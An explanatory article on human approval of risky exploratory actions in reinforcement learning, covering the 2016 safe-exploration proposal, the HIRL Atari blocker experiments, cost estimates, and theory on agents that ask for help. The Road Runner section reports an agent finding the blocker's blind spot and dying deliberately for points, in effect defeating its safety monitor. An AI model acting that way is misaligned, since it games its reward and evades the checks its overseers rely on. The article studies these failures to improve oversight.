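# Human approval of risky exploratory actions as a remedy for unsafe exploration

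## Unsafe exploration and the 2016 proposal to ask a human first

Unsafe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting and observing the results. The program, called an agent, has to try actions whose effects it cannot yet predict to find out whether they work better than the ones it already uses. Some of those actions do irreversible damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. One remedy it sketched was to have a person check dangerous actions before the agent takes them. People are too slow to check all of the millions of actions a learning agent takes, so this remedy needs a way to choose which ones a person reviews.

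### Learning by trial and error

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward. In chess, the state is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward is the result of the game. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

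Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problems they describe with a fictional office-cleaning robot, which this section also uses. Its state is whatever its cameras and sensors register. Its actions include mopping, moving to another room and applying a product from the supply cupboard. Its reward measures how clean the office gets.

Many agents learn without any model of their surroundings, meaning that they have no way to predict what an action would do before they take it. A model-free agent of a common kind keeps a table of estimates instead. The entry Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

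Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones, and the learning rate α sets how much a single experience changes the estimate. The bracketed term is the difference between the value implied by this experience and the agent's previous estimate. The update changes only the entry for the action the agent took.

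An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would stick with the first decent option it found. So it sometimes has to explore by taking an action that does not currently look best in order to learn what it does. In the simplest method, epsilon-greedy exploration, an agent with ε set to 0.1 takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random other action the remaining 10%. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) compares the choice to finding the way to the supermarket in a new neighbourhood. You can keep following the first route that works, or occasionally lose a few minutes on an unfamiliar street that might be a shortcut.

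### Where a random action does real harm

The supermarket example works because the worst outcome is a slightly longer walk. Mistakes in video games also do little harm. A bad move lowers the agent's score, and Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that researchers who train agents on Atari games do not mind if the agent dies millions of times while mastering a game.

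Physical machines are different because a bad exploratory action can damage them. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot helicopter learning to hover. Epsilon-greedy exploration may crash it repeatedly because the random choice ignores risk, and a crashed helicopter cannot get itself back into the air to continue learning. On a power grid, the damage spreads beyond the machine. Fabrizio and colleagues (2025) use a simulated grid in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. When the current on a line exceeds a threshold, the simulator disconnects the line, and the rest of the grid may be unable to meet demand, causing a blackout. The blackout only ends a training episode in the simulator, but on a real grid it would leave people without electricity. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement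 Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, still lists strict safety requirements among the barriers that keep reinforcement learning out of real power systems.

More sophisticated exploration methods are not obviously safer. Some treat every untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise, which leads the agent towards whatever it knows least about. Others follow one exploratory plan over many steps. Amodei and colleagues suspect these could do more harm than random choice, because consistently following a bad plan can take the agent further than a single bad move.

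Even a large penalty can't prevent the first accident, because it doesn't affect the robot's estimate of an action until the robot has tried it. Suppose the robot has just mopped a floor with bleach and finds a bottle of acidic descaler that it has never used. Bleach and acid together give off chlorine gas. The designers have set a penalty of 1,000 for any injury, but the table entry for "apply the descaler here" is still at its starting value of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry drops to −100 after the first attempt, when the gas is already in the room.

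The robot is also likely to make that first attempt. If it has ten alternatives to its favourite action and explores 10% of the time, it picks the descaler on about one step in a hundred. Over 500 steps on bleached floors, the chance that it does so at least once is over 99%. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that a learner with a random exploration phase eventually enters every trap it encounters, where a trap is a state from which the agent can never recover its lost reward.

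Saunders and colleagues point out that a model-free agent without prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only if it has already tried that action or a similar one. Similar actions count because modern agents replace the table with a neural network, so a bad experience with one acid can lower the network's estimate for another, though someone still has to be exposed to the fumes the first time. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the human in charge finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Mopping slowly and leaving streaks are not catastrophic, so the agent may make mistakes of that sort as often as it needs to.

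An agent with a model could in principle do better. Chemists know to avoid certain compounds that no human has been exposed to, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent might likewise infer a danger from what it has learned in safe situations. But the agent has to acquire that model, and García and Fernández warn that exploring aggressively to build one can itself end in catastrophe.

Kosoy illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has two actions, a and b. In one world, a gives a reward of 1 every time, while b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that starts out not knowing which world it is in cannot experiment safely, because either action could trap it in the zero-reward state, and no algorithm does well in both worlds. The agent needs information from outside. For any task that people already perform, somebody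 has that information; for example, any professional cleaner could tell the robot about bleach and acid.

### What the 2016 proposal says

The most direct way to give an agent outside information is to write it into the program. A robot helicopter, for instance, can have a fixed rule to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Hard-coded rules work when the designers can list in advance everything that might go wrong, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. Simulation lets the agent make its worst mistakes where they do no harm, but no simulator reproduces every complex situation. People are especially hard to simulate, and their reactions often matter most for safety.

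That leaves asking someone. "Human Oversight" comes last in a list of six approaches to safe exploration in *Concrete Problems*, and Amodei and colleagues give it three sentences. They propose checking potentially unsafe actions with a human, name two obstacles, and then name two challenges that a working version would have to meet. They attach no algorithm or experiment to it. The four points are nevertheless a good test of any scheme that relies on human approval:

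- **Volume.** The agent may take too many exploratory actions for anyone to check. Over a training run of 100 million steps, an agent that explores 10% of the time takes 10 million exploratory actions. At one second per check, that is about 2,800 hours of work, well over a year for a full-time employee.
- **Speed.** The agent may act too fast for a human to judge the action before it takes effect. Slowing the agent down is sometimes possible, but it also slows the learning.
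- **Judging risk.** The agent must be able to tell which exploratory actions are really dangerous and which it can safely take on its own.
- **Safe waiting.** The agent needs something safe to do until the answer comes.

Solving the two challenges would let the proposal get around the obstacles. An agent that judges risk well would send the human a handful of questions instead of 10 million, and an agent that can wait safely would give the human time to think.

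Waiting for approval is not always safe, because doing nothing is also an action. In discussing a different problem, Amodei and colleagues note that a robot carrying a heavy box cannot simply stop what it is doing. Someone has time to rescue a quadcopter high above the ground, but not one that is diving and a metre from the floor. The cleaning robot can wait safely while the descaler is still capped, but not once the bottle is tilting.

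Amodei and colleagues treat the volume obstacle as a problem of scalable oversight, which means training an agent properly when careful human evaluation of every example is impractical. For ordinary feedback, they suggest showing the agent its true reward only a small fraction of the time and letting it learn from signals that are easier to obtain for the rest. The analogy seems weaker for catastrophes, because sampling, the usual way to save human effort, doesn't work when a single miss is unacceptable. A robot whose supervisor grades one floor in ten learns more slowly or picks up a few bad habits, but if the supervisor checks only one bottle in ten, one of the unchecked bottles may be the descaler.

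Researchers studied learners that ask for help long before 2016. Jeffery Clouse's 1996 dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, combined reinforcement learning with instruction. Kosoy credits the "ask for help" setting to a 1997 work by Clouse, apparently the same one. García and Fernández describe two strategies that Clouse tried. In uniform asking, the learner requests advice on a fixed percentage of steps, spread evenly through training. In uncertainty asking, it requests advice when its highest and lowest value estimates for the available actions are close, which is assumed to mean that it has no clear preference. The second strategy gave odd results in mazes, where the true values of all the moves are nearly equal.

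Clouse's measure has a worse problem for safety. It picks out choices that look equally good, but a choice that might kill someone need not look as good as the alternatives. If the robot's entry for plain water is 20 and its entry for the never-tried descaler is 0, the estimates are far apart and the robot has no reason to ask, even though the 0 is only a starting value and isn't based on experience. Twenty years later, Amodei and colleagues named this the challenge of judging risk.

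### Watching, asking and blocking

Human approval can take three different forms. The example of the robot with its bottle of descaler shows where each one takes up the human's time. In all three, the overseer is the person who approves, blocks or replaces the agent's actions.

Under intervention, the overseer watches the robot continuously and overrides a dangerous action before it takes effect. If the robot reaches for the descaler, the overseer stops it and has it put the bottle back. Safety drivers in self-driving cars do the same job. The robot needs no sense of danger, because the overseer, who knows about the risk of chlorine gas, makes all the judgments about risk. However, the overseer also has to watch every harmless stroke of the mop and react before the liquid reaches the floor. García and Fernández trace this form back at least to a 1992 system by Clouse and Paul Utgoff, in which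 a teacher monitored the learner and supplied an action whenever that seemed necessary. They add that constant monitoring may be too burdensome in practice.

With a query, the agent stops and asks before acting. The robot notices that it has never used this bottle, leaves the cap on and sends the overseer a question. This form takes far less of the overseer's time, because they can do other work until a question arrives, and it is the closest to what Amodei and colleagues had in mind. But it works only if the robot recognises that it ought to ask. If it mistakes the descaler for the floor soap it uses every morning, it sends no question and the overseer never learns that there was a decision to make. Saunders and colleagues therefore set a strict standard for any program that decides when to call the human. For every new kind of catastrophe, the program must either block the action itself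 or make sure that a person is looking. Later researchers, including Kosoy, have proved that under certain assumptions an agent can meet demands of this kind while rarely asking.

The third form replaces the person with a blocker, an automatic classifier that stops dangerous actions. The overseer first intervenes by hand while the program records each action and the verdict on it. In an early version, described in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the program stored each catastrophic combination of state and action and blocked it from then on, so the human could leave once the list was complete. The list can never be complete for a cleaning robot, because the robot can come across the descaler under different lighting, in a different bottle, or on a half-dry floor. The blocker therefore has to generalise from examples, as did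 the one Saunders and colleagues trained for their 2017 Atari experiment.

A blocker runs at machine speed and without fatigue, which removes the volume and speed obstacles, but it introduces a new source of error. A false positive might stop the robot from using ordinary soap, leaving the office a little dirtier, while a false negative might let it use the descaler. Designers can reduce false negatives by making the blocker stricter, but this increases false positives, and a strict enough blocker would prevent the robot from cleaning anything. They have less control over distribution shift, which occurs when the agent meets situations unlike those in the blocker's training examples. If the overseer's examples all came from the second-floor supply cupboard, nobody has tested the blocker on the bottles in the basement, which the robot will eventually reach if it keeps exploring.

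## The 2017 Atari experiment: a human blocks, then a trained classifier takes over

Saunders and colleagues tested the blocker in 2017 on three Atari games, where mistakes harm nobody and researchers can count every one. They wanted an agent to learn each game without any catastrophes, using only a few hours of a person's time. They succeeded in two games. In the third, the agent found ways to die that the blocker did not recognise. The researchers calculated that a harder game would take at least a year of human labour.

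### How the overseer trains a replacement

Saunders and colleagues call their scheme HIRL, for Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning. It puts the overseer between the agent and the game, and it runs in three stages:

1. A person watches a new agent play for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. At each step the overseer sees the state s and the action a that the agent proposes. Harmless actions go through. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action a* to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty r* in place of its reward. The program stores every pair (s, a) with a label recording whether the overseer blocked it.
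2. With the game paused, the researchers train a neural network on these labels to predict which actions the overseer would block. This network is the blocker.
3. The blocker takes over and the game runs at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours while the agent goes on learning. The overseer has no more work to do.

The blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and stops the action if the score exceeds a threshold. Because false negatives mattered far more to the researchers than false positives, their method is to start with a very low threshold and raise it only until the agent can learn the game.

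The blocker also has to replace the action it stops. In Pong it always substituted "up", and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner the agent received the penalty and had to choose again. The program never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so that the agent always had a move, but this meant a dangerous action could still go through if every available action was dangerous.

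In each game the researchers picked one event and declared it a catastrophe.

| Game | Event treated as a catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

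The overseer can prevent any of these events by changing the action at the last moment. If the Pong paddle is about to enter the forbidden zone, the overseer moves it up, which takes no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong is harder to prevent, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the overseer sees the trouble, no move will help. Saunders and colleagues left catastrophes of that sort out of the experiment. Driving has many such catastrophes. A safety driver can brake for a pedestrian at a crossing, but can do little once the car has entered an icy bend too fast.

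### Two clean results and a leak

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents that had played no part in its training. Some had other network designs, one used a different learning algorithm, and one had previously been rewarded by the researchers for entering the forbidden zone. A team could therefore label once and reuse the blocker, at least when the danger is as easy to see as a band at the bottom of a screen.

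In Space Invaders, the agent starts each episode on the left. Once the overseer had stopped it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier, where it received no penalties. It rarely went under the other two barriers, so the overseer had almost no examples of it shooting them. The researchers estimated that waiting for enough examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right instead.

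Saunders and colleagues published a short conference version in 2018 that covers only Pong and Space Invaders. It compares the 4 hours of labelling for Space Invaders with an estimated 125 hours to supervise all 5 million frames of training. At their labelling rate of about 40,000 frames in 4 hours, supervising every frame would take 500 hours. The agent picked a new action only on every fourth frame, which probably accounts for the difference.

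In Road Runner, the agent controls a cartoon bird that eats seed and flees a coyote. The bird can stay alive on Level 1 by running away, yet agents often learn to get it killed there. Dying at the right moment makes the bird repeat part of Level 1, where an agent that has not mastered Level 2 scores more points than it would by moving on. A perfect blocker would prevent every death and so remove this exploit.

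An early version of the blocker kept deaths very low at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the bird running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting for the coyote. The blocker's training examples came from the first few hours of play, and the researchers presume that a bird at the top of the screen looked too different from those examples.

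This is distribution shift, and the reward made it worse. A classifier with a rare blind spot would normally make only rare mistakes, but this agent explored for millions of frames, so it was likely to find the blind spot eventually. Because dying there earned points, training then made it die there repeatedly. The agent was in effect searching for inputs that defeat the blocker. The other two games do not reward the agent for the forbidden act in this way, which may be part of the reason their blockers kept working.

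The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. They do not report adding any examples from the top of the screen, so labelling errors probably caused some of the trouble. The new rate is still one death every 10,000 frames, or about 1,600 over another 16 million. This is a large improvement on no oversight, but it falls far short of an agent that never dies on Level 1.

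Blocking could also have made the games harder to learn, since the game responds to a different action from the one the agent proposed. Saunders and colleagues saw no sign of this, and their blocked agents improved faster than agents that received penalties without being blocked. But *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports experiments in which training gradually diverged when a safety controller often took over from the learning policy, apparently because the data switched abruptly between their behaviours. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some learning rules ignore being overridden while others adapt to it.

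### Why a large penalty was not enough

The experiment included penalty-only agents to test whether blocking was necessary. At first, a human overseer blocked all their catastrophes. After that, nothing was blocked, but each catastrophe brought a penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so no reward gained through a catastrophe could outweigh it. The Space Invaders algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out a penalty that large. The agents learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time, but the catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

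Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations for why the Pong agent kept attempting catastrophes. The agent draws its actions at random from a set of probabilities, so even a well-trained agent will occasionally draw a bad one. The agent might also be forgetting what it had learned. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers took an agent trained under HIRL and counted the catastrophes it attempted per episode, with the blocker still in place. They then switched off the randomness and the learning, separately and together.

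| Catastrophes attempted per episode of Pong | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions drawn at random from the agent's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing only the randomness raised the rate of attempted catastrophes. Switching off only the learning cut the rate to a quarter, and with both removed, the agent attempted none. These results strongly suggest that forgetting was the cause. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to the catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

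The agent forgets because, once it has learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no penalties. Training on that experience keeps adjusting the same network, which gradually erases what the network had learned about the zone. The agent then enters the zone again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had described this cycle and proposed training a separate network to predict imminent catastrophes. Its warnings would lower the value the agent learns for an action. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders explains that a self-driving car caught in this cycle would occasionally have to run people over, for as long as training continued, to relearn that it should not.

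The blocker doesn't forget, because the researchers stop training it before it takes over. But it has to stay in place as long as the agent is learning. In the same interview, Saunders expects an agent to eventually stop proposing blocked actions and then be safe to deploy. The Pong figures support this only for an agent that has stopped learning and no longer picks actions at random.

A fixed blocker also cannot learn about dangers that appear late. Saunders says that in many domains a full handover may be impossible, and someone must either keep watching or return when the agent meets a new situation. Some robotics researchers have recently trained the intervening program alongside the robot instead. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes such a system, in which a learned program decides when to take control and when to hand it back, and a person can still take over as a last resort.

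### What the labels cost

To see whether HIRL could work beyond these games, Saunders and colleagues derived a formula for C, the time a person spends overseeing the agent. It is the average time the person needs to judge one observation, multiplied by the number of observations in the blocker's training set:

C = t_human × N_all

Most of those observations are harmless, but the blocker needs to see some minimum number of catastrophic ones, N_cat. If ρ is the ratio of all observations to catastrophic ones, then N_all = ρ × N_cat, and

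C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples. The overseer's total time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The overseer needed so little time because the new agent often headed towards the forbidden zone, about once every two minutes of the overseer's time. After 200,000 frames it had learned to keep away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, the overseer would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds to teach the blocker the same simple rule. That is about 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts.

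A blocker for a more careful agent therefore takes more human time to train, because the overseer has to watch more harmless actions to see each dangerous one. This is a problem for real applications, where nobody would want to start with an agent that attempts a catastrophe every 166 steps. A careful agent may still need a blocker, since its caution may not carry over perfectly to a new environment.

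The overseer also has to work longer when the dangers are hard to reach. Saunders and colleagues give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, where the catastrophe to prevent is the character walking off a ledge and dying. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and the researchers estimate that the overseer would have had to work for a year or more. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, which they take as the limit of human speed, reviewing 100 million frames would take about 2,800 hours. At the 0.8 seconds measured in Pong, it would take over 22,000 hours, more than ten years of full-time work. HIRL therefore avoided the 2016 problem of too many actions for a human to review only for dangers that the agent meets early and often.

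### Lowering the cost

People cannot judge frames much faster, so Saunders and colleagues mostly propose ways to reduce the other two terms of the formula. A classifier that learns from fewer examples would lower N_cat, and having overseers explain why they blocked an action might too. Calling the overseer only when the agent approaches danger or an unfamiliar situation would spare them most of the harmless frames. Agents that learn faster could help or hurt, because they get through the game sooner but also stop attempting catastrophes sooner, which raises ρ.

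Another suggestion is to seek out catastrophes early, so that the overseer sees many in a short time. The changed starting positions in Space Invaders did this on a small scale. *StepSafe* (2026) applies a similar idea to a monitor that checks an AI agent's work step by step. The monitor caught more violations, without stopping more harmless work, when its training data included staged violations of kinds that agents rarely commit in ordinary recordings.

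The remaining proposal is to give the agent a model of the world. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues tried this in two small grid worlds. Their agent learned to predict the next state and planned with those predictions before switching to model-free learning. A person blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps, then an automated blocker took over.

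On an island surrounded by water, this agent entered the water 22 times during training, compared with 157 times for a model-free agent with a blocker. In a simpler world with a fire to avoid, the counts were 7 and 54. The 22 failures on the island happened even though the blocker had caught every dangerous action in a separate test set, probably because the agent later reached situations that the test set did not represent well.

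In *Look Before You Leap* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues used predictions to address the catastrophes that the Atari experiment had left out. Before each action, their program simulates several future steps in a learned model, and a set of blockers scores every predicted step. If any score is too high, a planner chooses another action while there is still time to avoid the danger. They tested the program on five simulated control tasks, including one with a puck that cannot dodge a barrier at the last moment. The program caused fewer catastrophes than the methods they compared it with, including a version of HIRL.

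### Judging predicted behaviour instead of real actions

In all of these systems the overseer still has to watch the agent act. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method called ReQueST, in which a person judges imaginary behaviour instead. A program first learns a model of the environment and uses it to generate sequences of this behaviour. The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a network called the reward model learns to predict the labels. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. An agent acts in the real environment only after that, using both models to plan.

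The program chooses the imaginary sequences whose labels will help improve the reward model. For some, several copies of the reward model predict different rewards. Others have the highest predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good, or the lowest, which turns up unsafe states. A fourth group is unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

In a two-dimensional navigation task with a trap, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state without the agent visiting one during that stage, and the finished agent never fell into the trap. Agents trained on labels of real behaviour failed 75% of the time. But the experiment used programs that knew the correct labels in place of people, and the model of the environment came from random exploration, which might itself have been unsafe. Reddy and colleagues suggested replacing that exploration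 with recordings of experts behaving safely.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind tested the method with real people in a more complex setting, a three-dimensional arena with three apples to collect and, in one version, an edge to fall off. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring it while trying not to fall, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see next. Contractors then spent 10 hours rating predicted video clips by drawing a curve that rose as the agent neared an apple and dropped sharply near the edge.

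Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard model-free agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case before it learned not to. All of the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors as they explored. When the researchers removed the recordings of those falls and repeated the process, the finished agent was about as safe. However, it collected only two apples on average, compared with the standard agent's three.

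The arena took 170 hours of human work, compared with four and a half hours for an Atari game, though the arena is also a harder environment. Rahtz and colleagues doubt that the approach would suit tasks such as flying a helicopter, where only a few experts could supply safe recordings. It also works best when people can go close to a danger without triggering it. A contractor can walk near a cliff, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. The team also chose the reward model's settings by testing finished agents in the actual arena, including agents with poorly chosen settings, which would not be acceptable in a dangerous task.

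## Agents that decide when to ask: theorems and robots

In the Atari experiment, the overseer had to look at every frame. Theorists have proved that some agents can instead decide when to ask, and can ask less and less often. Robotics researchers have built systems that use similar criteria to decide when to ask, but without the proofs.

### Delegating whatever is not known to be safe

The theory starts from Kosoy's example in which one of two actions leads to a trap, and no agent can safely find out which by trial alone. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the environment resets after each episode. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can also hand the current step to an overseer (she says "advisor") and watch what they do.

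The overseer must never enter a trap, and in every state they must have at least a small probability of taking the action that is best in the long run. They can spend most of their time on safe but pointless actions.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds and how the overseer behaves. It draws one hypothesis according to their current probabilities, follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on its list. If any implies that the overseer would never take that action in the current situation, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates to the overseer.

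Suppose the cleaning robot has two hypotheses about the descaler. The first is that it is the best product for this floor, and the second is that it gives off chlorine gas. An overseer who avoids traps would never use the descaler if the second were true, so the robot delegates. If the overseer pours the descaler, the robot can rule out the second hypothesis. Each time the overseer chooses water instead, the first hypothesis becomes less likely, because if it were true, the overseer would sometimes use the descaler. Without the second condition, the robot could learn nothing from the overseer's choice of water.

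Kosoy proved that the number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps for a discount factor γ. For a million steps, that is about 32 delegations, ignoring constants. As the horizon grows, the agent's average loss compared with the best possible policy shrinks towards zero, so the agent can perform far better than its overseer.

However, both bounds grow as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With ten hypotheses, the 32 delegations become about 1,000, and the bound on the agent's loss reaches its maximum, so it guarantees nothing at this horizon. A small risk also remains because the agent drops hypotheses that become very unlikely, and one of them could be true.

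Kosoy's analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so it needs a way to apply an answer about one situation to another.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replaced the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity. Their agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole task. If every step carries a one-in-a-million risk, the agent has only a 37% chance of surviving a million steps.

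Learning theorists usually ask for the average loss per step to approach zero, which allows any number of fatal mistakes as long as they are rare enough. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's overall chance of survival with that of the overseer, whom they call the mentor. They want the gap to approach zero as the task gets longer. This is possible because the agent knows the length of the task in advance and can be more cautious in a longer one.

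The agent never observes the probabilities. It learns only from the overseer's actions when it asks, and it can reuse those answers because of an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Here x is the current situation, written as a list of n numbers, and x′ is another situation. The overseer's actions in these situations are m(x) and m(x′). The probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x is μ(x, a). The inequality means that copying the overseer's action from x′ changes the risk by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

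Whether this assumption holds depends on how the situation is described in numbers. If a bottle of descaler differs from a bottle of floor soap only in the small print, their camera images are almost identical but the right actions are very different. The assumption then holds only if the description puts the two bottles far apart. The agent does not have to know this description in full, but it must be able to measure distances in it.

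### Why rare questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with local generalization and even if the overseer would certainly have avoided one.

In their proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. The proof divides the range into many small sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the greatest danger in the middle. Both are safe at the boundaries, so the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives the agent no information about any other.

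With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, which account for about 900,000 steps, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Each mistake carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but after 450,000 of them the agent's chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent fails because the overseer's behaviour has no pattern that the agent could learn. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the overseer's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. One option is to assume that the class has finite VC dimension, which means that it allows every possible combination of two actions only on sets of situations up to some fixed size. For example, if the overseer always switches between the two actions at a single threshold, the agent has only one number to find. Under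 this assumption, no small group of situations can be too likely to come up. A stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension, works even if an adversary picks each situation.

Under either condition, the following algorithm brings both the rate of asking and the extra risk of catastrophe towards zero:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies. On a small random share of steps, it queries the overseer and reduces the weight of candidates that would have acted differently.
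2. On other steps, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action this candidate proposes.
3. It finds the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the overseer took that same action. If even this situation is too different from the current one, it queries the overseer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent makes a mistake, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

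### What the guarantee costs

The bound on the number of queries over T steps grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions in the description of a situation. The bound on the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, they come to:

| Dimensions | Queries | Extra risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
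| 10 | about 720,000 | about 52% |

In one dimension, the agent asks on one step in ten. Answering would take the overseer about 22 hours at the 0.8 seconds per judgment measured in Pong. In ten dimensions, the agent asks on almost three-quarters of steps, and the bound on the risk is still close to useless. The task would have to reach 10^42 steps before the agent asked on only one step in ten. These are upper bounds, so an agent that keeps meeting similar situations could need far fewer queries. But a raw camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem does not make human approval practical for a robot that relies on camera images.

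An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments that never reset and where some actions are irreversible. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the overseer would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier measures compared the agent only with the best it could still do from wherever it had ended up, so an agent stuck in a trap could get a perfect score.

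Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's average reward approaches the overseer's while its rate of asking falls to zero, even with infinitely many possible states. Their proof shows that any algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the overseer. The new bound on queries over T steps in n dimensions is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is about 32,000 for a million steps in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one has no guarantee of outperforming a mediocre overseer.

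The 2025 paper describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use. The algorithm needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. Starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of queries, because the agent would not have to ask about every kind of situation. In all three theoretical models, the overseer also answers within the same step, so the agent never has to find something safe to do while waiting.

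### Robots that ask when a state is new or success unlikely

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents a robot controller that asks for help on two grounds. The robot learns by imitating a person's actions instead of exploring for reward like the Atari agents, but it must also decide when to ask.

The first ground for asking is novelty. The researchers train several copies of the robot's policy on different random samples of the human examples. The copies output similar actions in familiar states. If their actions vary widely, the robot is probably in a state that the examples did not cover.

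The second is risk, which here means the chance of failing the task. A separate network estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal from the current state. The estimate is needed because a familiar state can still be difficult. A robot threading a ring over a cylinder may have seen the last centimetre many times and still jam the ring against the side.

The person sets a budget for how often the robot may ask, such as 1% of steps. The program then sets each threshold so that only the top 1% of states visited so far would exceed it. After a request, the person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to theirs and its estimated risk is below the median. This stricter condition stops control from switching back and forth.

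In the ring task, the robot requested help because of novelty on 1.15% of steps and because of risk on 0.79%. After training, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for one trained by a supervisor who watched continuously and chose when to step in. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test reduced the number of successes to 49.

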